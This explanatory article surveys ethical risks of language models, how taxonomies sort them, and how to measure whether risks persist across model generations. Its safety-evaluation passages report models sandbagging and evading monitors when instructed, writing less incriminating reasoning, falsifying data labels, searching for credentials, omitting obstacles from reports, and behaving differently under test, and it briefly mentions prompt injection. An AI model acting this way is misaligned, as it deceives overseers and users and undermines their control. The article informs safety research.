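# Ethical Risks of Large Language Models and Which Ones Persist as Models Change

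## What is an ethical risk of a language model, and what changes between generations?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of human writing. Companies build products on these models, the best known being OpenAI's ChatGPT. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. People ask these systems for recipes and computer code, and also for advice they might once have sought from a doctor or a friend.

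An ethical risk of a language model is the possibility that it will hurt or wrong somebody. It might insult an ethnic group, give away a home address, make up a court ruling or help a scammer write to pensioners. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 such risks and labelled each one "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether anyone had yet seen it happen. They finished the work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, and warned that the list would need updating. Developers have replaced their models many times since then, so parts of the list may no longer describe the models people use now.

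### Harm, risk and safeguard

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. If the chatbot says he can, and taking both puts him in hospital, he has suffered a harm, which means actual damage to a person, a group or society.

An ethical risk of a language model is the possibility of a harmful outcome, so it exists before a user types anything. Its seriousness depends on how likely the outcome is and how severe it would be. A chatbot may well get a film's release date wrong more often than it gets facts about the blood thinner warfarin wrong, but the warfarin error is more serious because it can lead to bleeding. The evidence also differs a great deal between risks. Bengio and colleagues note that some risks have already produced documented harms, while others remain uncertain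 but could be severe.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent the bad outcome. In the man's case, it could be training that leads the model to ask what else he takes, or a line under the answer telling him to check with a pharmacist. Safeguards also have drawbacks. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would avoid giving him a wrong answer but would also fail to warn him of any danger.

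A wrong answer from a language model does not necessarily cause harm. A man who gets wrong advice about a medicine may read the leaflet in the box, or his wife may be a nurse who spots the mistake. Researchers mostly count answers because they are easier to collect than data on hospital visits, so they infer much of what they know about harm from what models write.

### How a chatbot is built, and where harm gets in

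The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather text and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts that text well. For GPT-5.2, a model of December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists public internet pages, material from partner organisations, and information from users, trainers and researchers as sources. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests.)

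Several harms begin in pretraining, because its goal is to reproduce whatever patterns the text contains. Weidinger and colleagues explain that if the collection contains slurs, stereotypes or somebody's medical history, a model without further correction will tend to treat such passages as likely things to write. Pretraining also doesn't separate true statements from false ones. Building a model that mirrors which words go together is simpler than building one that represents whether a sentence is true. If thousands of web pages recommend ibuprofen for a bad back and far fewer mention warfarin, "yes, ibuprofen should help" is a very natural continuation of the man's question. Developers can clean the text first, and OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information, but nobody can read through a collection that large.

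In post-training, the next stage, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. This turns a predictor of web text into a model that answers questions, and it produces most of the model's refusals. It removes many of the faults of pretraining but adds a few. Raters tend to like agreeable answers, so the model can drift towards telling users what they want to hear. Fixing one fault can also cause another. Weidinger and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which methods for reducing toxic language biased models against marginalised groups.

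Newer models get another kind of post-training, in which they practise on tasks and learn to write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this helps models follow the company's rules and resist attempts to get around them. Before answering, such a model can consider whether the man might be on other medication.

Then the developer puts filters around the model, often classifiers, which are separate programs that check a question or a draft answer and can block it. Published test results do not always include these filters. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block) without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so its figures describe only one layer of the protection an ordinary user would face.

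Finally, there are the product features. With web search, the chatbot can find a current warning about warfarin, but it can also land on a page with hidden instructions for it, an attack called prompt injection. With memory, it can recall from last month that the man takes a blood thinner, which might save him but also means that a company now holds some of his medical information. Presentation matters too. Weidinger and colleagues worried that a human-like manner would lead people to overestimate what a system can do and rely on it unsafely.

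Some harms come mainly from how people use a finished system, as when a fraudster uses a model to write scam messages. Electricity use depends on both design choices and how many people use the system. Where a harm originates is only a partial guide to where to address it, since, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, a fix at a later stage is sometimes easier. For example, developers can't realistically remove every bad sentence about painkillers from the internet, but they could teach the model to ask users about other medicines.

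### Models, products and generations

GPT-6.2 Astra is a model, which is a set of trained parameters. ChatGPT is a product that combines a model with instructions, filters, search, memory and screen design. The same model can be used in several products. Companies can also build their own products on GPT-6.2 Astra through a programming interface, with more or fewer protections than ChatGPT has.

A product can change greatly while its model stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced that ChatGPT Work, a version for carrying out whole tasks, could now act on some websites where the user had signed in. Paying users could also have it start a task automatically when a new email arrived. Both features change what happens when the model is wrong or a stranger's email misleads it, even though neither makes the model more or less truthful.

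A model generation is a major new version, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4. A point release is a smaller step within one version, such as GPT-5.2, for which OpenAI described its safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5. Companies choose these version numbers, and they are a poor measure of how much has changed. A generation can also contain several models. GPT-6 comes as Astra, the most capable, and as the cheaper Sol and Luna, which OpenAI trained "with similar methods", according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. OpenAI released Sol and Luna on September 22, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol one week later.

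The same model name can refer to different versions. On October 7, OpenAI published new safety documentation, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to models that kept their names. According to its Astra card, the scores given for older models may come from later versions than the ones first released. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 appeared in November, an OpenAI employee said the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days, which some early reviewers had probably missed. Researchers who report testing GPT-6 Sol therefore have to include a date.

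### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's models are convenient to follow because the company has released so many. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, a descendant of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The important change for safety was post-training with human feedback, which *Transformer to GPT-5* (Banwait and Prabha, 2026) credits with making models more reliable. GPT-3.5 refused many plainly harmful requests, at least until users found ways to rephrase them. It worked only with text and could not look anything up, so it could not check what it wrote about warfarin.

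GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and could take images as well as text, so a user could send a photograph of a pill bottle or a stranger. OpenAI gave ChatGPT web access in 2023 and a memory of earlier conversations in 2024. These product changes created new ways for private information to spread.

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, in September 2024. This improved results on hard problems and also gave the people overseeing the model a chain of thought to read, where a plan to cheat on a task might appear before it affected the result. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that picks between them. Two people who asked the same question about painkillers could then get answers from different models without knowing it.

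GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do more as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. Earlier models could already use tools, but InfoQ (2026) described Astra as able to fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A chatbot in 2022 could give the man bad advice about ibuprofen, while an agent could order the tablets.

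OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that some risks grew with that launch and others shrank. The company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Yet Astra was also much harder to misdirect. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside content, the failure rate of its defence fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, its written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence of what it was doing, because Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers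 told it to underperform on purpose and evade the monitors, it could do so undetected.

A later version of a model is not always safer in every respect. OpenAI released the current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's findings on this point release in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Most alignment scores, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, stayed close to those of GPT-6 Astra. But resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development, and OpenAI recovered part of the loss by making the model more cautious about high-risk requests. The new model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

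### Why people expected newer models to be safer, and why others did not

The optimistic expectation rests on how developers work. Weidinger and colleagues believed in 2021 that every risk on their list had a feasible path to mitigation, and a company with millions of users soon finds out where its model fails. OpenAI collects jailbreaks that worked in earlier tests, checks that they no longer work, and trains new models against automated attackers. Greater ability should also help. A model that knows more pharmacology gives the man a better answer, and one that follows a long conversation can detect signs of danger that no single message contains. A more capable model may also avoid the trade-off between refusing too much and refusing too little. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. Some of this evidence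 overstates the improvement, because OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat older models, whose lower scores the company calls "expected". But half of those prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in generating Astra's training data, and Astra still refused at high rates, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to memorised answers to a known test.

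Others expected greater ability to make some risks worse. Weidinger and colleagues traced one privacy risk to models becoming good at inference, since a system that correctly guesses a person's illness from scattered remarks harms that person's privacy. Skill at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Better answers also attract more users and more trust. If a new model is wrong about medicines half as often but three times as many people ask it, the number of wrong answers rises by half, and fewer of those people will check the leaflet. Energy use may also rise, because cheaper training can tempt developers to build larger models. Safety tests may become less reliable too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness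 than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz concludes from this trend that if tests become more misleading while people give models harder tasks, a new model that only matches the old one's safety scores is probably less safe.

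## How do researchers sort the risks into categories?

Worries about language models come from linguists, AI safety researchers, scholars of race and gender, civil society groups and journalists. A taxonomy sorts these worries into named categories so that people can compare them and divide up the work. The choice of categories matters because a team that compares GPT-5 with GPT-4 using a list of known risks will not score any risk the list leaves out.

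### The 2021 list

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted their 21 risks into six areas. For each area they named a mechanism, meaning how the harm comes about.

| Area | Mechanism | Risks already observed in 2021 | Risks anticipated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model faithfully reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some groups | None |
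| Information hazards | The model outputs private or dangerous facts that its training text contains or lets it infer | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; revealing other secrets |
| Misinformation harms | The model treats false or poor statements as likely ones | Spreading false information; causing material harm, for example through bad medical or legal advice; leading users into unethical or illegal acts | None |
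| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm on purpose | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | The product holds conversations with people | Stereotypes from giving an assistant a gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on a human-like system; exploiting users' trust to get private information |
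| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used products built on the model benefit some groups more than others | Environmental costs of running models; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

Discrimination risks arise because the model accurately reproduces writing that contains prejudice. Weidinger and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Allocational harm means that somebody loses a resource or an opportunity, as when a recruitment tool passes over women's CVs. Representational harm means that a group is demeaned or misdescribed, even if nobody loses a job. Some of these risks involve no offensive language. In one of their invented examples, a chatbot defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children, which leaves out single parents and gay couples. In another, a chatbot answers a question about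 dolphins in English but says it doesn't know when asked the same question in Czech.

An "information hazard" is true information that can do damage when it spreads. Examples include a leaked home address and, less obviously, a chatbot's accurate answer to a suicidal person's question about methods, when it should have suggested a helpline. Weidinger and colleagues also distinguish leaking from inferring. A model can leak a diagnosis only if the diagnosis was in its training text, but it might infer one from a stranger's remarks by using patterns it learned from other people. The victim may not notice the difference, but the developer will, because removing private data from the training text does little to stop inference.

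The misinformation category covers falsehoods that nobody intended. When someone asks a model for a false story to deceive others, researchers call the result disinformation and classify the risk under malicious uses. Cleaner training text would reduce misinformation but would not eliminate it. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

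The risks in the interaction area arise because the product is a conversation. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a user who asks what to cook for dinner. The model replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they feel. A recipe website can't collect information about a user's emotions as easily.

The last area is the least coherent. Its stated mechanism is that products benefit some groups more than others, which explains unequal access reasonably well but has little to do with the water used to cool data centres.

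These six areas follow different principles. Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation concern the text a model writes, while malicious use concerns what a person intends. Interaction harms depend on the setting, and the last area depends mostly on how widely people use the technology. As a result, one event can belong in several areas, and similar harms can fall into different ones. For instance, an assistant that presents itself as a submissive woman spreads a stereotype, but Weidinger and colleagues list this under interaction rather than discrimination.

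### What the 2022 revision changed

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, at a conference on fairness and accountability. They kept the six areas but renamed two, as "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". They folded unethical advice into the risk of material harm from bad information. They combined private information and other secrets, which had been separate, into one entry for leaks and another for inferences. They also gave manipulation of users its own entry. The paper gives the total as 21 risks but has headings for only 20.

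The larger change was in the use of the labels "observed" and "anticipated". In 2021 these were notes attached to each risk. The 2022 paper discussed the ten observed risks in full, with evidence and possible remedies, and sketched the ten anticipated ones more briefly in a separate subsection. The authors expected risks to move from anticipated to observed over time.

Two risks changed labels between the 2021 and 2022 versions. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, and unequal access went from observed to anticipated. Neither move followed from a clear change in the evidence. The 2022 text supports the new label for disinformation with two examples, a student who used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news and research in which human raters could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by people. Both examples were already in the 2021 version. For unequal access,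 the 2022 summary table still cites evidence, even though the text now labels the risk as anticipated.

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" are a poor record of harm, because "observed" can mean that a model has shown the ability to do something, even if no one was harmed. The threshold also seems to have been a matter of judgement. The labels are still useful for showing what researchers expected at the time. Fraud, for example, was an anticipated risk in 2022. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though they had little systematic data on how common or severe it was.

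### Merging 74 lists into one

Other researchers published their own lists, which became confusing because the same word could refer to different risks. A "privacy" risk could be a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, tried to combine the lists in a public database run from MIT and the University of Queensland. The database covers AI in general, including language models.

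The search for the MIT AI Risk Repository returned 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions which records to show next, and stopped when relevant ones no longer appeared. This left 43 documents. Recommendations from experts and authors later added 31, for a total of 74. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents. The first version of the database, in August 2024, had about 770 risks, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

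Many of the 1,725 entries describe the same worry, because the team copied each category and subcategory in its original wording. For example, "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are separate entries. The total mainly shows how much has been written about AI risks, rather than how many different ways AI can hurt people.

To merge the lists, Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the extracted risks into it, changed the categories to accommodate risks that did not fit, and repeated this until the categories worked. They soon found they needed two taxonomies, because some authors had sorted risks by how they arise and others by the damage they do.

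For the causal taxonomy, the team began with a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classed the ways an AI system could become dangerous by when this happened and whether the cause lay inside or outside the system. After three rounds of changes they had three questions to ask about each risk:

- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause it?
- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
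- Timing: does it occur before or after the system's release?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. If someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the answers are human, intentional and after release.

The domain taxonomy started from the 2022 list by Weidinger and colleagues. Three groups of risks did not fit this list: failures and limits of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers or failures of government to manage them. Slattery and colleagues added attacks to the privacy domain, put races and weak governance with the socioeconomic harms, and made system failures a seventh domain. The seventh domain covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, have dangerous abilities, or are unreliable or opaque. It also covers the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer, and problems that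 arise when several AI systems interact. The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

By combining the two taxonomies, a user of the database can look up, for example, every privacy risk that humans cause on purpose, which a single list of areas would not allow.

### Sorting by source of danger, or by age

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, uses a much simpler division. It sorts risks mostly by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unreliable performance and loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy, which could occur even if the systems worked properly and nobody meant any harm.

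The 2026 edition covers less than the 2025 edition because Bengio and colleagues decided to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts as topics, and they describe their work as complementing that of others who assess such concerns, including a United Nations scientific panel. The change was a decision about scope, made after consultation, and is not evidence that experts stopped considering bias a serious problem or that newer models are less biased.

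*Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models from Long-standing Issues to New-emerging Dilemmas* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses "emerging" in another sense. The survey separates long-standing issues, such as copyright infringement, systematic bias and data privacy, from newer problems such as truthfulness and social norms. Sorting problems by age doesn't show which ones will persist, because an old problem can shrink while a newer one grows. It does help to show which problems language models inherited from earlier software, such as the mishandling of personal data.

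### One conversation under every scheme

In the warfarin example, the man's back hurts, he is worried, and he asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen he can safely take. He mentions the heart condition he takes warfarin for, which he has kept from his employer. The chatbot tells him what he seems to want to hear and makes up a figure for the safe daily dose. The company that runs the chatbot stores the conversation.

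| Scheme | The invented dose | The stored disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Misinformation harms | Human-computer interaction harms |
| MIT repository, by cause | AI system, unintentional, after release | Human, intentional, after release |
| MIT repository, by domain | Misinformation | Privacy and security |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malfunctions (reliability) | No category |
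| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | Newly emerging (truthfulness) | Long-standing (data privacy) |

The wrong dose is the easier part to classify, since Weidinger and colleagues give wrong medical dosages as an example of misinformation that can hurt people. But if the man believed the chatbot because it sounded like a kind doctor, the problem is also overreliance, and the MIT repository's definition of overreliance mentions medical emergencies. The repository's coders had to put each risk in the single most relevant domain, so they would have to choose between misinformation and overreliance.

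The man's disclosure belongs with the interaction harms in the 2021 list because he typed his secret into a chat window. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people reveal things in conversation that would otherwise be hard to find out. Information hazards, by contrast, concern what a model learned from its training text or can infer from it. If the company later trained a new model on the chat, and that model revealed the man's heart condition to a stranger, his secret would become an information hazard.

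The reason for the false answer is the hardest part to categorize. Researchers call it sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 2021 list has no entry for sycophancy, and its closest mention is a remark about chatbots that agree when a user brings up a harmful stereotype. In the MIT repository, a coder who focused on the chatbot's sycophancy might choose the subdomain for systems that act against their users' goals, while another coder would see the same conversation as an ordinary false statement.

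Now suppose the chatbot had found the dose on a web page where somebody had planted it to hurt people. The man takes the same tablets and suffers the same injury, but under the three-way split the case moves from malfunctions to malicious use. In the MIT causal taxonomy, the cause changes from an AI system to a human and from unintentional to intentional. Under a scheme that sorted strictly by type of harm, both cases would count as bleeding injuries. None of the schemes here is that strict, and even the MIT domains, which are supposed to describe outcomes, include one for malicious actors.

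The choice of categories affects any comparison between old and new models. If the next version of the chatbot invented fewer doses but stored more of what users disclose in memory, someone using the 2021 list would record an improvement in one area and a decline in another. The 2026 three-way split has no category for the decline, so someone using it would record only the improvement.

### Which risks do the lists cover most?

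Slattery and colleagues counted how many of the 74 documents cover each kind of risk. More than three quarters cover the safety and failures of AI systems, and more than three quarters cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. Yet neither list by Weidinger and colleagues has a separate area for system safety. Only 7% of the documents cover interactions between several AI systems, and only two documents (3%) cover the welfare of AI systems.

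The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Of the risks that the team could classify by cause, 62% occur after release and 13% before it, with the rest mixed or unspecified. Authors attribute risks to AI systems (42%) about as often as to human decisions (38%). Intentional and unintentional causes each account for 35%.

These figures show which risks people include in general lists. They are weaker evidence of what researchers study, because Slattery and colleagues left out papers on a single category of risk, such as a paper on gender bias in translation software. They also left out work in languages other than English, and only 13 of the 74 documents are specifically about large language models. The counts also don't show which risks matter most, because the database has no information on how likely or severe each risk is. Its creators say that the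 right balance between risks before and after release would depend on such evidence.

Some newer lists start from reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository describes one by Li and colleagues (2025), based on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another by Stanley and Lettie (2024), based on 135 incidents with chatbots and similar systems. This approach avoids labelling a risk "observed" just because a model could in principle cause it. However, people can only report incidents they notice. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose may make the news, while one that gives slightly worse answers to Czech speakers probably will not.

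### Objections to taxonomies

The most common complaint is that the categories overlap. The warfarin conversation fits several of them, and privacy appears in two areas of the 2021 list. If two research teams put the same event in different categories, their totals cannot be compared. Slattery and colleagues, who accept overlap between their own domains, observe that many taxonomies give up clear boundaries to avoid leaving anything out.

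Overlap between categories is defensible, at least when the categories exist to guide repairs. Weidinger and colleagues separate leaked secrets from inferred ones, even though both violate privacy, because the remedies differ. One incident can need both remedies without the categories being badly defined. Overlap is harder to defend when the categories are used for counting. To show that a risk has fallen by half, researchers need to know that different people would sort the same cases in the same way. In the MIT project, a single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would agree with the results.

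A second complaint is that the categories are too broad for assessing a particular product. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false information, which may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one in creative writing. It calls taxonomies "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but objects to using one standard assessment across products. This differs little from the position of Weidinger and colleagues, who excluded risks that depend on specific applications and wrote in their 2022 version that what counts as safe enough may depend on where people use the model. A hospital that buys a chatbot can use "misinformation" from the list as a heading, but it still has to work out which wrong answers would hurt its patients.

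Taxonomies may also draw attention towards risks that are easy to name and test. Researchers can count slurs in a thousand answers fairly quickly. It is harder to notice that a model writes stories with male villains but never female ones, since the pattern appears only across many stories. Some stereotypes make sense only to people who know a particular place. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody was analysing or evaluating several of their risks in language models, partly because suitable tools were not readily available. A list can hide this problem by giving well-measured and unmeasured risks one line each.

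A list of risks that builds on an earlier one can repeat its gaps. Slattery and colleagues based their domains on the 2022 taxonomy, and they admit that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular perspective. They tried to limit this effect by coding each risk as its source worded it and changing the categories when risks did not fit. This produced a new domain, so the starting list did not dictate the result, but the researchers could still only find risks that somebody had already written down.

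But a list can also direct attention to risks that nobody can yet measure. The 2021 taxonomy included four malicious uses that were all only anticipated at the time, and naming them gave developers a reason to prepare. Having a category for interactions between AI systems also makes it much easier to see that few frameworks discuss those interactions. Without any taxonomy, researchers would still favour what is easy to measure, and the neglected risks would be harder to spot.

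The objection that has gained the most force since 2021 is that the original list has no category for a model that acts on its own. If an agent orders ibuprofen for the man without asking him, it need not have written anything false, toxic or private, and nobody used it maliciously. Overreliance is the closest category, but he may never have relied on the agent for medicines. The gap was partly deliberate, because Weidinger and colleagues left out risks they expected to depend on abilities several years away and pointed readers to other work on them. They did mention an experiment in which negotiating programs learned to deceive each other without being designed to.

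Newer schemes make room for such cases, with the MIT repository's seventh domain and Bengio and colleagues' inclusion of loss of control among the malfunctions. These categories fit a system that defies its developers better than an agent that buys the wrong thing while trying to help. The unwanted order could count as a reliability failure, a conflict with the user's goals or a loss of human control over a decision.

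## How can one tell whether a risk has persisted?

A risk persists if it stays serious in newer models. But "serious" can refer to how often harm occurs, how bad the worst cases are, or how much harm there is in total, and one of these can fall while another rises. The methods used to compare old and new models can also make a risk seem to shrink or grow when it hasn't changed.

### Rate, severity and total harm

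The rate is the share of answers that do harm. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 of a chatbot's answers were harmful in 2023 and 1 in 1,000 is harmful now. The chance that any one answer is harmful would have fallen by three quarters.

The total also depends on how many people use the chatbot. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to an OpenAI figure recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

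| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | 1.2 billion |
| Answers per week, at ten per user | 1 billion | 12 billion |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 (invented) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful answers per week | 4 million | 12 million |

If the chatbot has twelve times as many users and causes harm at a quarter of the rate, it causes three times as much harm, as long as each person asks as much as before. Its rate would have to fall to 1 in 3,000 to keep the weekly total at 4 million.

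Use per person has probably grown too, which would make the increase larger. CTV News quotes OpenAI as saying that people use the technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it. According to OpenAI, outside developers' use grew from 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute in 2023 to more than 15 billion by the time ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. That is 75 times as much text, while the number of ChatGPT users grew ninefold, although newer models also use more tokens per answer because they write out their reasoning. However, the 1.2 billion is a "collective" figure that may include people who use only OpenAI's other products.

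A man deciding whether to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen cares about the rate of bad advice, while a hospital that treats people who got it cares about the total amount. Neither number shows how much worse off chatbots make people, because some would have found bad advice elsewhere.

Severity concerns the worst cases, which an average can hide. OpenAI simulated coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

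Severe failures tend to be rare, so a small test can miss them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. A chatbot that gave no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 questions could therefore still give up to 3 per 1,000 in real use, which would be 36 million a week if it gave 12 billion answers a week.

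### The same test on successive models

The simplest way to compare two models is to ask them the same questions. If the older model gives 40 dangerous answers to 1,000 questions about medicines and the newer one gives 10, a change in the questions can't explain the difference.

However, the newer model may have been trained on the same questions, since researchers often publish their tests and the pretraining text of later models can include them. A model that has memorised the expected answer about warfarin may still fail when somebody asks about a different blood thinner.

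A test also stops being useful when nearly every model passes it. On the Consensus version of HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.6, 95.5 and 95.5. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, they scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7. Someone who looked only at the Consensus scores would think nothing had changed. OpenAI drops tests that recent models have nearly mastered, including two for prompt injection, and introduces harder ones. This keeps the tests informative but makes it harder to track a risk over time, and the company warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

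Harder tests can favour the newer model if developers build them from older models' mistakes. OpenAI designed its current safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it tests for hallucination with conversations in which users of earlier models reported errors. If two models each fail on a random 10% of questions, then on a test of only the questions the older model failed, it would score zero and the newer one about 90%, although neither is better overall. Real models tend to fail on many of the same questions, which reduces the distortion.

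### Audits with new questions

An auditor can avoid leaked questions by writing new ones for each round, as the rating company NewsGuard does with false claims in the news. But it is hard to keep the rounds equally difficult. A chatbot may do worse in October than in April because October's false claims were more convincing, or too recent to appear in its training text. The auditor can make the comparison fair by also asking the older model the new questions, but only while the developer keeps that model available.

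New test questions can also be unlike the ones people normally ask. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety tests, describes LifeTox, a dataset that covers requests for life advice. Its creators argued that existing safety datasets rely mainly on prompts from testers playing attackers, which makes the scenarios predictable and repetitive. An auditor who wrote new prompts of this kind every month would still learn little about how a chatbot responds to a worried man with a bad back.

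### Records of real conversations

Usage logs record what people ask, but the mix of questions changes over time. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of health questions and 0.1% of all others, and health questions make up 10% of its use. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.29%. A new model then halves both rates, and people trust it enough that health questions grow to 40% of its use. The overall rate rises to 0.43%, even though the new model is safer for both kinds of question.

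Researchers can avoid this problem by replaying old conversations with each model. OpenAI did this in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, while another program imitated their tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

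The fall is therefore probably not due to chance, but part of it may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's. The tasks were also coding jobs inside one company, which are poor evidence of how either model would answer a frightened teenager. Outside researchers can rarely run a similar study, because the companies hold the logs and users expect privacy.

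### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm that has already happened, so in principle it comes closer to measuring harm than a test does. But it doesn't count harmless answers, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it. If more journalists write about chatbots, the number of reported incidents can rise even when chatbots do no more damage than before.

It is also hard to decide what to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* groups 19 news stories from September 2025 about a NewsGuard audit in which the rate of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. The entry classes the audit as an incident that harmed communities and includes an AI-written explanation, but it identifies nobody who believed a false answer. Although all 19 stories covered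 the same audit, the monitor labelled 18 as incidents and one as a "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but had not occurred. A researcher who counted entries would add one incident to the 2025 total, one who counted stories would add 19, and one who counted identified victims would add none.

### Graders and chance

Researchers usually can't read thousands of answers, so they use a program called a grader to mark them. A crude grader counts any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If a teenager asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous, this grader would mark down a reply that urged them to call a poison helpline at once. A new model that helped carefully would look worse than an old one that refused everything. OpenAI instead checks whether an answer breaks its safety policies, and separately measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

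Graders also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe research in which toxicity detectors flagged harmless sentences for mentioning a minority group and missed subtle hate speech.

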